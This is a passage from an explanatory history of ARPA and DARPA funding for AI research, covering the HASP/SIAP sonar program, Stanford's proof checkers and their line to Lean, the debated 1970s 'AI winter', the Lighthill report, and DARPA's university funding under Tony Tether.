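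The loss was in robotics. SRI had used Shakey to study how one machine could see its surroundings, make a plan, carry it out and recover when something went wrong. The consultant left the physical work to the mechanic, and LADDER had no body or camera. SRI did not build another mobile robot until the 1980s, and by then DARPA wanted one again. According to Fikes and Garvey's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020), the agency's Strategic Computing Initiative, announced in 1983, included an autonomous land vehicle for the Army. The military's lack of interest in robots had lasted only about ten years, but no one can know how much further SRI would have got in that time with steady support.

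### HASP/SIAP and the sound of ships

The Navy used arrays of underwater microphones to listen for ships, above all submarines. Analysts identified the vessels from the pattern of lines their sound made on a display. Automating this with standard statistical methods would have taken more computing than the military could reasonably afford. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation*, by Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, who built the resulting system, says that Roberts had the idea of trying AI methods. In 1972 he asked a Stanford group to study the problem with a company experienced in such military work. Because the work was classified, it took place at the company.

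They compare the task to spying on an embassy party with hidden microphones. Many people talk at once, they move in and out of range, plates clatter, and the guests who matter most keep their voices down. At sea, storms and animals add noise, and the sound of one ship can seem to come from several directions.

The first year was largely a failure, but the group learned from it that it could not list the possible situations at sea the way Dendral listed chemical structures. Dendral, which Feigenbaum had helped to create, found the structure of a compound by systematically generating the possible structures and ruling most of them out. The group then adopted the blackboard design of Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other speech system. The first version, HASP, ran until the fall of 1975, and its successor, SIAP, ran from 1976 to early 1980.

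The program built up its picture of the ocean in stages:

1. It joined short line segments on the display into longer lines.
2. It grouped lines whose frequencies were related, because a rotating part produces a basic frequency and multiples of it.
3. It attributed each group to a source, such as an engine, a shaft or a propeller.
4. It assigned sources to a vessel and estimated the vessel's class, position, speed and course.

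Experts supplied the rules for moving between stages, each weighted by how much confidence it deserved. One rule attributed matching groups of frequencies on two channels to the same source, with a confidence of 0.6. Another raised the weight of two classes of ship by 0.3 if the sound from a source they shared had been stable for a while. The program could also use information from outside the signal, such as shipping lanes and intelligence reports.

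Nii and colleagues published an example in which the program has detected two sources and assigned them to one vessel, because the ratio between them fits a known relationship between a ship's shaft and its propeller. The vessel's class could be one of four, code-named Cherry (weight 8.4), Iris (6.9), Tulip (6.2) and Poppy (4.8). A Cherry's propeller should produce a particular further pattern that the program has not yet detected, so the program adds this pattern to a list of things to look for. Finding it would strengthen the case for Cherry.

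Reasoning in both directions saved computing because the program did not have to search every signal for everything. The builders warned that it also risked "finding what is being looked for", and advised strong checks on any guess that started from an expectation. The weights were informal too. A score of 8.4 was not a probability, and nobody could say exactly how much more likely it made a Cherry than an Iris. Fikes and Garvey write that early methods of this kind sometimes gave anomalous results in important situations, and that researchers eventually preferred Bayesian networks, which combine evidence according to the laws of probability.

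### How the sonar program did against analysts

The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government, compared SIAP with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments between December 1976 and March 1978. In the first, on detecting and classifying vessels in a restricted scene, the program gave "results comparable to an expert analyst". In the second, which tested whether it could combine information from several arrays, SIAP interpreted the scene as well as one analyst and better than the other.

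In the third experiment, SIAP processed the signal automatically and reported significantly more vessels than the analysts did, and the extra contacts were errors. ARPA had required the team to use signal-processing software that another contractor had developed for a different purpose. This software tended to break one broad line into several narrow ones, and it smoothed away clues that HASP had relied on. The team later wrote new rules that almost eliminated the problem.

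These are good results, but two analysts are a small comparison group, and MITRE's findings come from the summary by Nii and colleagues. HASP also had an easier task than a complete system would, because people prepared its signal descriptions. The builders estimated that their approach needed 100 to 1,000 times less computing than conventional methods, but MITRE's three experiments were not designed to measure this.

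The SIAP project ended after a demonstration on real ocean data in real time. Its builders wrote about how it would perform "if the system were deployed", so it was apparently not in regular use when the tests ended. By 1982, the same team or others were building derivatives that worked alongside a human operator. The published account doesn't make clear whether any of these became part of the Navy's surveillance system, and the answer may be secret.

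In return, AI research got a tested general method, the blackboard design. Researchers used blackboard programs to interpret X-ray images of protein crystals, analyze aerial photographs and generate plans, and others wrote software packages to make such programs easier to build. Some of the credit belongs to Hearsay-II, the original blackboard program, but HASP showed that the design also worked on a very different problem with years of data. Hearsay-II had missed the 10% error target and ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy, so a funder judging it only by its speech scores would have had little reason to keep it.

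### Formal reasoning at Stanford

The Stanford laboratory's work on formal reasoning included a proof checker. A person wrote a mathematical argument in a precise logical language, and the program checked whether each step followed from earlier ones. McCarthy had proposed proof checkers in the early 1960s and hoped eventually to use them to prove that computer programs were correct.

In August 1975, two days before Russell's message, ARPA refused to spend as much as Stanford wanted on work so remote from defense problems. ARPA refused only the amount, so this did not necessarily end all the work. Richard Weyhrauch, who led development of the laboratory's proof checker, FOL, was still publishing about it from Stanford in 1980.

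ARPA was happier with the laboratory's changes to its vision research. Vision researchers could switch to aerial photographs and keep most of their methods, whereas it was harder to find a military application of mathematical proof that anyone would fund in 1975.

### From Stanford to Lean

Before the refusal, Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, worked at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory in 1971 and 1972. He built a proof checker there called LCF, which led to today's proof checkers. Long proofs filled the computer's memory, and users could not easily add new commands.

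Milner moved to Edinburgh in 1973 and solved both problems with a new design. The program treated theorems as a special type of data that only a small, trusted part of the software could create, by applying rules of logic. Once it had a theorem, it did not need to store all the steps. Users could write their own programs to search for proofs, however complicated or unreliable, because a faulty one might fail to find a proof but could not create a false theorem. Milner and his colleagues designed the programming language ML for this purpose, and it influenced many later languages.

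Others built on this design. Researchers at Cambridge developed Isabelle and HOL, which was originally meant for checking computer hardware. A French group began Coq in 1984 and combined LCF's way of building proofs with a different logic. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, using a logic close to Coq's. Modern systems of this kind, called proof assistants, let the user and the computer build a proof together while a small core checks every step.

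That division of labor suits AI well, because language models can produce convincing arguments that contain mistakes. A mathematician with a proof in Lean needs to trust only the checker and the statement of the theorem, not the model that wrote the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's models found the proof, and a version in Lean followed one day later.

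The military eventually found a use for proof assistants too. In 2012 DARPA began a program to build software that attackers could not easily break into. Its contractors ran an unmanned helicopter on software that included an operating-system core other researchers had proved correct in Isabelle. ARPA headquarters was wrong about the long-term value of formal proof to defense, but it would have had to wait almost forty years to find out, and Heilmeier had said he wanted results from AI in much less than twenty.

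### Was the refusal a mistake?

Lean is only weak evidence that ARPA should have paid for FOL, the Stanford project it did not want to fund in full. FOL is at most a distant relative of Lean. Milner had left Stanford before August 1975, and British funders supported his work in Edinburgh, so ARPA's decision could not have stopped it. Lean also has important ancestors outside Stanford, including Automath, a language for writing checkable proofs that the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn began in 1967.

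With more money for FOL, some of these advances might still have come sooner. Weyhrauch was interested in programs that could reason about their own reasoning, and a larger group might have taken this further.

A single memorable case is also a poor basis for judging a policy. Suppose an agency refuses 50 proposals that would each have cost $1 million, and one of the ideas becomes important 40 years later. People will remember that refusal and forget the other 49. Judging whether refusing was a bad policy requires knowing what all 50 would have produced for $50 million, how much of that other funders paid for anyway, and what the agency got from the projects it chose instead. Statistical studies of directed funding can answer such questions better than one case can.

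### When a target helps

A measured target and a military user are two different requirements, though Heilmeier asked for both. The table separates them.

| Project | Money from ARPA | Measured target set in advance | Intended military user | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech understanding | $3 million a year for five years, shared by several groups | Yes | None definite | Harpy met the target, but ARPA funded no second phase |
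| Shakey | Supported from 1966 to 1972 | No | None definite | ARPA ended support, and SRI changed subject |
| HASP/SIAP | Supported from 1972 to early 1980 | No numerical target published | Sonar analysts | Performed about as well as two experts |
| Formal reasoning | Less than Stanford requested in 1975 | No | None | Related work flourished elsewhere |

The speech target helped because it described an ability that nobody had yet achieved and left researchers free to choose their methods. Five years gave them enough time to build systems that failed and learn from them. Researchers also helped set the numbers, and Roberts accepted a vocabulary one-tenth the size he had wanted. If ARPA had demanded the best possible score each year, or required every group to use modules like those of Hearsay-I, Carnegie Mellon would probably not have reached Harpy by 1976.

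HASP also benefited from working on its user's problem. Real ships did not behave like chemical compounds, so the group had to give up a method that had made it famous. The analysts gave the project a standard of comparison that was hard to dispute. But ARPA went too far when it specified the signal-processing software. That restricted the method without clarifying the goal, and the team had to spend time fixing the problems this caused.

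A target does harm when a group can meet it only by dropping the question it was working on. Hearsay-II was meant to respond sensibly to people who did not follow a fixed grammar, and Reddy thought that evaluating its full potential would take many more years of intensive research. Harpy could meet every goal without addressing this problem. Shakey is a clearer case because the consultant and LADDER, though good projects, did not require a working robot.

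A formal reasoning project could have had a measurable goal without a military user. ARPA might have asked Stanford to check a complete mathematics textbook by a set date and at a set cost. By 1977, L.S. van Benthem Jutting in the Netherlands had translated a whole textbook on the foundations of analysis into Automath and checked it by computer. Such a project would have met Heilmeier's requirement for "midterm and final exams" by giving ARPA a way to measure progress. It would still have failed his question about national security, at least with the answers available in 1975.

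These four cases are not a fair sample of what ARPA supported or refused. People wrote their histories largely because something important came of them. Projects that met a target but led nowhere, or that lost their funding and disappeared, are much harder to find.

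## Did AI research shrink in the 1970s, and was the Amendment the cause?

AI research as a whole grew in the 1970s. ARPA's money for the main laboratories probably bought less as prices rose, and more of it went to applications, but there is no sign that ARPA's total spending on AI collapsed. The Amendment contributed to the shift toward applications, mostly before 1974. Budget pressure, doubts about AI's usefulness and Heilmeier's own views explain more of the later changes.

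The story of a first AI winter combines three claims: that funding for AI fell, that ARPA changed what it funded, and that the Amendment caused both. Either of the first two could be true without the other, and both could be true without the third.

### The case for a winter

AI research depended on one office, IPTO, so a change in that office's policy could do a lot of damage. Arthur Norberg, the historian who interviewed Newell, wrote in a 1997 article for the Computing Research Association that AI research "virtually owes its progress" to IPTO.

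The most direct testimony against the Amendment comes from Roberts, who became head of IPTO in 1969. Roland and Shiman quote his recollection that the law "forced us to generate considerable paperwork" and to defend projects on a different basis. IPTO had to take on more development work, relative to research, to get a mix it could defend. When it described AI to Congress, it emphasized the possible impact over the theory. Roland and Shiman add that the Defense Department changed its policies to comply with the law and kept the changes after Congress dropped the strict test.

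Heilmeier then set stricter funding terms. According to Roland and Shiman, he kept IPTO's total budget flat while he was director but cut basic research in AI. They call this period "AI Autumn".

Other writers connect the Amendment with what Heilmeier did. Telepolis argues that the Amendment, even after Congress softened it, harmed the atmosphere at ARPA. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, a history of AI, covers the Amendment, Heilmeier's years and a crisis in research funding in one chapter.

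In this version of the story, the law got defense officials used to asking for a military payoff, and Heilmeier was later much stricter about requiring one. This is consistent with the fact that no AI contract failed the 1970 review. It is plausible, and harder to refute than the popular claim that Congress simply cut off AI funding.

The National Research Council gives much the same account and treats the Amendment as the most important outside event. But it also says that the flow of ARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", although demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Its history is one of the main sources for the usual account, yet it largely contradicts the claim about money while supporting the one about purpose.

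### Members and mentions

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that there was an AI winter in the late 1980s. He thinks the idea of an earlier one, from 1974 to 1980, comes more from online summaries than from historians, and he offers two measures as evidence against it.

SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 19% a year from 1969 to 1973, and by about 23% a year from 1973 to 1978, in what should have been the worst part of the AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the increase was not just a result of more people working with computers. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

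Haigh's other measure is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of scanned books. Its use rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. It had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age for AI.

Neither measure tracks funding. Joining SIGART cost far less than running a laboratory, and members did not have to be doing AI research. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and "a diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" who thought AI might be relevant to them. Much of the growth could have come from this last group.

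Printed mentions are even weaker evidence, because a book announcing that AI had failed would raise the count as much as one praising it. Haigh notes that several books of the period attacked the field's promises, and that HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had made thinking machines a popular subject.

Other signs of growth are harder to dismiss. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded their own national association in 1979. MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the 1977 program, which makes it hard to argue that newcomers had displaced the old centers.

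Haigh grants that the elite laboratories may have suffered. He thinks this helps to explain the AI winter's reputation, because their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Newell was angry in 1976 about losing a freedom that a new assistant professor at a university that had never had an ARPA contract did not have.

The field could have grown even as funding tightened at the top. Suppose a funder's AI budget stayed the same in dollars from 1973 to 1978. US consumer prices rose by about 47% in those years, so the budget would have bought about a third less. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as SIGART, real funding per researcher would have fallen by three-quarters. Haigh's graph would look the same, but researchers competing for that budget would have good reason to complain.

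### ARPA's money

A yearly budget series would answer much of this question, but the published histories give only scattered figures. The table shows them in 1975 dollars, adjusted using consumer prices.

| Budget | Year | Amount at the time | In 1975 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPTO | 1965 | $15 million | $26 million |
| ARPA, all programs | 1968 | About $280 million | $430 million |
| ARPA, all programs | 1977 | $235.5 million | $209 million |
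| ARPA, all programs (requested) | 1978 | $280.5 million | $231 million |
| IPTO | 1982 | $82 million | $46 million |
| DARPA's AI research | 1984 | $77.6 million | $40 million |

In its statement to Congress on the fiscal year 1978 budget, DARPA requested $280.5 million for the whole agency, $45 million more than in 1977, and said that the budget had been about the same ten years earlier. After inflation, the agency had lost more than half of its buying power between 1968 and 1977. Robert Fossum, Heilmeier's successor, similarly said in 1981 testimony cited by Roland and Shiman that the agency's funding had fallen steadily in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976.

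These totals don't show what happened to AI. ARPA's budget could fall simply because the agency had transferred a program elsewhere, and it transferred 17 to the armed services in just the year before the 1978 request. IPTO's budget was higher in 1982 than in 1965, even after adjusting for inflation, but it could have risen and fallen several times in between.

The AI figures are also hard to compare over time. In the 1960s much of the money was part of larger projects, such as Project MAC, and IPTO had no separate AI program until Roberts set one up. By 1975 the budget line was "Intelligent Systems", which included computer terminals but left out speech. The yearly federal figures that the National Research Council reproduced begin in 1984, just after DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative. The start of the fiscal year also moved from July to October in 1976.

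By 1984 AI research had more money. Excluding Strategic Computing, DARPA's AI spending that year was about $29 million, or $15 million in 1975 dollars. Licklider's total of more than $50 million over more than ten years suggests roughly $5 million a year before 1975. The two figures probably cover different work, but the gap is large enough to suggest real growth over the decade. Funding could still have fallen in the late 1970s and then recovered quickly.

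SRI lost its support for Shakey in 1972, and the speech program, worth $3 million a year, ended in 1976. The speech money may have been the largest single loss to AI in the decade, unless ARPA spent it on other AI projects. But ARPA said in April 1975 that it planned to keep the Intelligent Systems budget level.

A budget that stayed level in dollars gradually shrank in real terms, because prices rose by about 67% between 1974 and 1980. Computers were a partial exception because the same performance was getting cheaper, but laboratories spent most of their budgets on other things, including graduate students, whose cost was not falling.

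ARPA's support for the main laboratories probably fell somewhat in real terms during the mid-1970s, with a few projects losing all their funding. The evidence does not support a general collapse from 1974.

### What the money was for

The shift toward applied research is much better documented. The Defense Department's research budget categories include 6.1 for "research" and 6.2 for "exploratory development", which is closer to application. According to Roland and Shiman, all of IPTO's money in the 1960s was in category 6.1. At the beginning of the 1970s, about 60% of the office's funding went to basic research and 40% to applied research. In fiscal year 1980, the split was 42% basic and 58% applied.

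If these figures are right, most of the shift came before Heilmeier. The basic share fell by about 40 percentage points around the time Roberts took over and by another 18 over the rest of the decade. But AI researchers may not have changed what they did around 1970. The percentages cover all of IPTO, which was then building the ARPANET, and a working computer network would count as applied under almost any definition.

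The labels on research could also change more than the research itself. In the interview quoted by Telepolis, Newell said that some people at ARPA regarded the push for products as a tactic, promising applications to get enough money to continue basic research as well. Others, he said, only wanted the useful results.

By 1977 more than the labels had changed. DARPA's budget statement listed machine intelligence among the agency's most exploratory efforts, as groundwork for future technological revolutions. Even there it named three tasks: electronic warfare, finding submarines and reading Morse code. DARPA chose them because they required special skills and a lot of people. The statement placed computers that could answer questions in ordinary language under command and control, and it listed speech understanding as a terminated program.

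This shift could have reduced exploratory research considerably even if nobody cut the AI budget. If an office's total budget stays level but the share it spends on basic research falls from 60% to 42%, basic research loses 30% of its money. If prices also rise by 13%, as they did between 1975 and 1977, the loss is about 38% in real terms. The actual loss for AI in those two years was probably smaller, since part of the shift may have come before or after. But a researcher who wanted to work on general problems could easily have experienced it as an AI winter.

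Other agencies eventually made up some of the difference, paying for more of the basic work as Heilmeier had wanted. The 1975 planning outline included a guess that ARPA supplied three-quarters of all support for AI. In 1984, according to the National Research Council's figures, DARPA provided 49% of federal money for basic AI research, civilian agencies provided 27%, and other defense offices provided the rest.

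### What the Amendment contributed

The Amendment came too early to explain a slump that began in 1974, since Congress had replaced the strict test by the end of 1970. Haigh dates the law to 1973, which makes it seem closer to the slump than it was.

The indirect case rests mostly on Roberts, who was in a good position to know. But other changes happened around the same time as the Amendment. In 1969 he gave AI its own formal program. The National Research Council thinks a separate budget line inevitably led to more scrutiny, because IPTO had to justify it to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress. ARPA's leaders had also been pressing for military value since their 1967–68 review. An official defending a new AI budget would have faced awkward questions even without the Amendment.

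Roberts also wanted applications for his own reasons. Before joining ARPA he worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where he felt his computing group was "probably twenty years ahead of what anybody was going to use". In an interview quoted by Roland and Shiman, he said he had wanted to get out of the ivory tower and into the real world. He would probably have moved IPTO toward development anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with less paperwork.

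Congress's interest continued after the strict test ended. The National Research Council says the Amendment and the spirit of the times created the conditions in which some members of Congress questioned AI research on chess, checkers and speech. This may be partly why Licklider asked McCarthy in 1975 to leave chess out of his proposal. The effect was real but modest, since researchers could study the same kind of search problem under another name.

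The Council also reports that several of the Defense Department's basic programs in computer science moved to NSF because of the Amendment. The researchers involved then faced a different style of review. The large AI laboratories stayed with ARPA, so the transfers can't have caused those laboratories' troubles.

Without the Amendment, IPTO's staff would have defended basic research more easily between 1970 and 1974. It is much less clear that the laboratories would have received more money, or that Heilmeier would have treated them differently.

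### Inflation and defense cuts

Federal research funding began to fall before the Amendment. *Federal obligations for research and development, by agency*, a table that begins in 1967, shows total commitments falling from $16.5 billion that year to $15.3 billion in 1970. They were back to $16.5 billion in 1972, but prices had risen by about a quarter, so the government was still buying about a fifth less research than in 1967. These totals include the space program, which was shrinking as the Moon landings were completed, so they overstate the pressure on computing budgets.

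Defense officials thought budget cuts mattered more than the law. MacArthur told Physics Today in early 1970 that the Pentagon would lose less research to section 203 than to the 13–15% cut it already had to make in basic and applied research that year. GAO's later figures for the disqualified projects support his prediction.

Inflation reduced what a fixed budget could buy, especially in 1974 and at the end of the 1970s. Carnegie Mellon's limit of $1.5 million a year, for example, dated from about 1972. By 1975 the university would have needed about $1.9 million to buy the same things.

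With a growing budget, ARPA could have paid for Morse code and sonar projects without taking people off other work. Licklider's plan depended on this kind of growth. The budget squeeze probably made the change of purpose more painful, but it does not explain why ARPA wanted the change or why AI had more trouble than other parts of IPTO.

### Disappointment with AI

Computer networking is a useful comparison because the same office funded it, under the same laws and the same director. Roland and Shiman write that Robert Kahn, who managed ARPA's networking projects, had no difficulty justifying them to Heilmeier. The projects worked and were already useful to the military. The comparison is imperfect because Kahn and Heilmeier had known each other since graduate school, but it suggests that AI's funding trouble came partly from the field itself.

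The field had promised a lot. Simon predicted in 1960 that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organization. He expected that within ten years they would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information. But in 1976 the speech recognition system Harpy still needed a fixed grammar to understand a sentence.

AI researchers also had a new theoretical reason for pessimism. In the early 1970s computer scientists identified a large class of problems, called NP-complete, for which no known method keeps computing time from growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher quoted by Haigh, writes that people in the field found such problems "everywhere they looked", including in planning, learning and game playing. A program that handled ten blocks might be hopeless with a hundred.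 This made quick breakthroughs less likely, though AI was still possible because a program can often find a good answer without solving the hardest cases.

Mathematics probably didn't have much influence on Pentagon budgets. The officials Licklider described were asking where the intelligent weapons were, and a proof about computing time would not have changed the question, though a few obvious military successes might have. If AI had produced something as convincing as the ARPANET by 1974, Heilmeier would probably have left more of the basic research alone, since he accepted long and risky projects in fields he believed in.

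### The Lighthill report

Britain had its own dispute about AI. In 1973 the Science Research Council, which funded much of British university science, published a survey of the field by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. According to Haigh, the survey was meant to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI center.

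Lighthill supported both practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He objected to the ambitious research meant to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence, and he was especially critical of robotics. The historian Jon Agar, whose analysis Haigh cites, points out that AI was open to this attack because researchers had presented narrow achievements as steps toward general intelligence. A critic could therefore accept the achievements but deny that they brought general intelligence any closer.

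The National Research Council describes how the report could have affected American funding. The report raised questions in the United States, and the Defense Department set up a panel, including some leading AI researchers, to assess ARPA's program. The panel raised some of the same doubts and informed Heilmeier, then an assistant director in the Pentagon's research office. On this account, which relies on a 1982 study by Fleck, the two reports led ARPA to move money out of robotics and toward research with a definite mission.

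The dates cast doubt on the part about robotics. ARPA stopped funding Shakey in 1972, a year before Lighthill's report came out. By May 1973 Crocker and Feigenbaum were already explaining a new ARPA policy to the laboratory heads. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher to whom Licklider sent the Easter Message, said Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

Amarel may have overstated his case. A skeptical report by a scientist as famous as Lighthill was useful to anyone in the Pentagon who already had doubts, and the American panel gave Heilmeier some of the same arguments before he took over ARPA. But Heilmeier was also hearing complaints about IPTO from other defense offices, and he would very likely have demanded applications even without Lighthill's report.

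Haigh considers it unclear how, or even whether, the Lighthill report's attack on one controversial laboratory led to a broad international collapse in funding. The report probably mattered more in Britain, where it targeted Michie's laboratory, but British funders kept funding some closely related work, including Milner's proof checker at Edinburgh.

### Heilmeier's arrival

Heilmeier became ARPA's director too late to have started a slump in 1974, unless he was already influencing the agency from the Pentagon. That is possible, because his job there from 1971 covered computer science. The timing of his appointment fits the changes of 1975 to 1977 almost perfectly, and his instructions led to the laboratories' short extensions and redirected projects.

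Heilmeier called ARPA "NSF West", a copy of NSF across the Potomac River, because he thought it was doing a civilian agency's job. This was close to Mansfield's view of military research. The Good Science Project suggests that ARPA sometimes took a narrow view of military usefulness because of war, tight budgets and the preferences of individual directors. In Heilmeier's case, tight budgets and his own preferences seem to have combined.

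Comparing Heilmeier with his successor gives a rough test of how much depended on the director. Fossum, who took over in 1977, did not share Heilmeier's pessimism about AI. When Kahn made growth in IPTO's budget a condition of becoming head of the office in 1979, Fossum readily agreed, and by 1982 the budget had risen to $82 million. Section 204 was in force the whole time, both when Heilmeier held the budget level and when Fossum raised it. The political climate had also improved by then, so it is hard to give Fossum all the credit.

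The emphasis on applications outlasted the flat budget. IPTO still spent 58% of its money on applied research in fiscal year 1980, after Heilmeier had left, and the Strategic Computing Initiative later raised the applied share of federal AI funding further. Under that program, AI researchers had far more money than in 1975, but they had also promised to deliver a robot vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval air battles.

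## What do later studies show about funders who demand relevance?

Funders seem to get more from research when they ask applicants to propose something useful than when they specify the product themselves. The best evidence comes from US Air Force contests for small companies. This evidence does not show that relevance tests are harmful in general, because even the contests that let companies propose their own ideas asked for something the Air Force might use. Studies of biomedical research suggest that long grants with room for failure encourage exploration, and that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change subject.

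These studies compare similar people or firms under different funding terms, which is hard to do for the AI laboratories of the 1970s. DARPA came under pressure for results again in the 2000s. Its figures for that period are better, but too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of that pressure.

### DARPA under Tony Tether

Tony Tether directed DARPA from June 2001 to February 2009. He was an electrical engineer who had run one of its offices in the early 1980s. In an interview for DARPA, he recalled Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld telling him to make the agency what it had been 20 years earlier, when its director was on the verge of being fired. Tether understood this as an instruction to take risks. He thought DARPA's offices had become "separate fiefdoms", and he moved control of their funds into his own office. He also met regularly with former directors, including Heilmeier,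 and with Mansfield's old opponent Foster.

Tether, like Heilmeier, favored risky projects and wanted them to have customers. According to the Good Science Project, he made many funding decisions depend on a "budget wedge", a commitment by one of the armed services to pay for the project after a certain stage. This was a stricter test than asking who would want the results, as Heilmeier had. Requiring this commitment should reduce the number of successful projects that nobody uses. But it also gives a veto to the services, which budget around their current needs and can't easily set aside money for a result that nobody can describe yet.

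DARPA also used go/no-go reviews, in which it decided every 12 to 18 months whether a project would continue. Computer scientists thought this interval was too short for fundamental research, according to the briefing paper in the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005). Suppose a project needs five years and faces a review at the end of each of the first four. If it has an 80% chance of passing each one, its chance of reaching the fifth year is about 41%. A professor hiring a doctoral student for five years might therefore choose a problem that is sure to show progress within a year.

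Early reviews let the agency move money out of failing projects quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018) describes a similar system a decade after Tether left. Program managers set milestones before a program starts, and continued funding depends on progress toward them. DARPA often rejects proposals for not being ambitious enough, and accepts that attempts at large advances may fail. The agency has hundreds of projects and can tolerate many failures, but a university group with one DARPA contract has much less reason to be relaxed about failure.

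### Where the university money went

DARPA's spending on computer science rose slightly, from $546 million in fiscal year 2001 to $583 million in fiscal year 2004. Over the same period, the amount that went to universities fell 43%, from $214 million to $123 million, and their share of the total fell from 39% to 21%.

DARPA did not budget by academic field, so it worked out these figures for the Senate Armed Services Committee by going through more than 400 projects one by one. It also gave reasons for the decline, with amounts for most of them.

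| Area | To universities, 2001 | To universities, 2004 | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | The program moved from research to building supercomputers |
| Intelligent software | About $28 million | About $8 million | The research had matured and moved into military applications |
| Information assurance (computer security) | $20 million | $4 million | More of the work became secret |
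| Asymmetric threats (mainly terrorism) | $11–12 million | None | Congress ended the program |
| All computer science | $214 million | $123 million | |

The four reductions add up to about $100 million, slightly more than the total fall of $91 million, so universities must have gained a little elsewhere. More than half of the fall came from high-performance computing, where companies such as IBM and Cray took over building the machines. Intelligent software, the area closest to AI, accounted for about a fifth. DARPA's fifth reason was growth in secret programs, from which universities received nothing.

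Only some of these changes came from pressure for quick results. Congress ended the terrorism program, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, probably explain much of the secrecy. The changes in supercomputing and intelligent software are closer to what Heilmeier did in 1975, because DARPA moved money from research to applications and left others to start new research.

The figures also leave out money that reached universities through other contractors, which came to $75 million across all fields in 2003. But Stephen Keckler, a computer architect at the University of Texas, told IEEE Spectrum (*US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*) that the research universities do as subcontractors tends to be "more confined and less creative". His own DARPA grants came up for renewal every two years, which he called a very short horizon.

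### Lazowska and Patterson's complaint

Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, two leading computer scientists, attacked DARPA's policies in a May 2005 editorial in Science. They argued that secrecy, limits on foreign researchers and go/no-go reviews were driving universities away. In their view, DARPA had shifted from advancing the field to "bridging the gap" between basic research and usable technology, and had left NSF to support long-term work almost alone.

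In a longer version that July in *Computing Research*, Lazowska and Patterson described the strain on NSF, whose computing directorate was funding only 16% of the proposals in its competitions, the lowest rate of any NSF directorate. NSF's computer security program was funding 8%. They called on their colleagues to present the country with a compelling vision of future research, which suggests they thought researchers had explained their field badly.

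DARPA can't be responsible for all of that strain. NSF's computing directorate received more than twice as many proposals in 2004 as in 2000, but the 24 top computer science departments had increased their faculty by 27% over roughly the same period. Scientists in other fields had also started applying for computing money, and NSF had made its grants larger, so it could award fewer of them. The House Committee on Science concluded that it was difficult to tell how much of the increase in proposals came from researchers leaving DARPA.

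Some of the Pentagon's advisers shared the concern. The Computing Research Association's *Defense Science Board on the Impact of Changes to DARPA IT R&D* (2005) recommended an appendix on how DARPA's changes would affect the department's long-term mission, from a report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory committee. In a passage Lazowska and Patterson quoted, the board said that DARPA's withdrawal from microchip research had "created a vacuum" and that nobody had taken over its leadership.

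McCarthy, who had argued over the same issue 30 years earlier, told the New York Times that American computing had benefited more from longer-term work "than from the deliverables". Robert Kahn, whose networking research had prospered under Heilmeier, was more sympathetic to DARPA, saying that it was under pressure to be relevant and that times had changed.

### DARPA's reply

Tether denied that DARPA had turned away from universities or from long-term research. He told the House committee in May 2005 that the agency was giving universities about $450 million a year across all fields, and that its funding of individual universities had mostly stayed level. Its budget for basic research had tripled, from $54.9 million in 1999 to $169.9 million in 2005. He argued that computer science had received a smaller share because DARPA increasingly funded teams from several disciplines.

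This reasonably answers the charge that DARPA had abandoned universities, but it largely concedes the point about computer science. The basic research budget was less than 6% of DARPA's total, so it could triple without replacing much of what universities had lost elsewhere.

Tether also complained that his critics never clearly said what research was not being done. He thought they were really saying that computer scientists had done good work in the past and were entitled to the funding they were used to. Defenders of exploratory research would find this challenge hard to answer, because nobody can list the discoveries that an unfunded project would have made. But critics could name neglected problems. Patterson told IEEE Spectrum that chips with several processors had caught programmers unprepared, and that "we really don't know how to write software in this new model".

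Both sides in the dispute over sensor networks could be right, because a professor could lose a project even though the program spent more on universities overall than planned. DARPA's program for networks of small battlefield sensors had spent $26.1 million on universities instead of the $18.8 million originally planned. But the New York Times reported that DARPA had reduced or ended the work on as many as five campuses, and DARPA acknowledged that it had cut some university projects while expanding others. It planned to give the next phase to defense contractors and keep parts of it secret.

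Sherwood Boehlert, the committee's Republican chairman, was not persuaded by what he called "rather defensive testimony". He concluded that federal funding did not adequately support longer-term computer science.

### What the targeted AI projects produced

DARPA continued to support AI under Tether. It expanded "cognitive computing", which aimed to build computers that would learn about their users instead of making users learn about them. SRI's CALO project, from which Siri came, was part of this effort. The decline in DARPA's support for university research on intelligent software therefore overstates the decline in its support for AI, because some of that support had moved to a new program with a new name.

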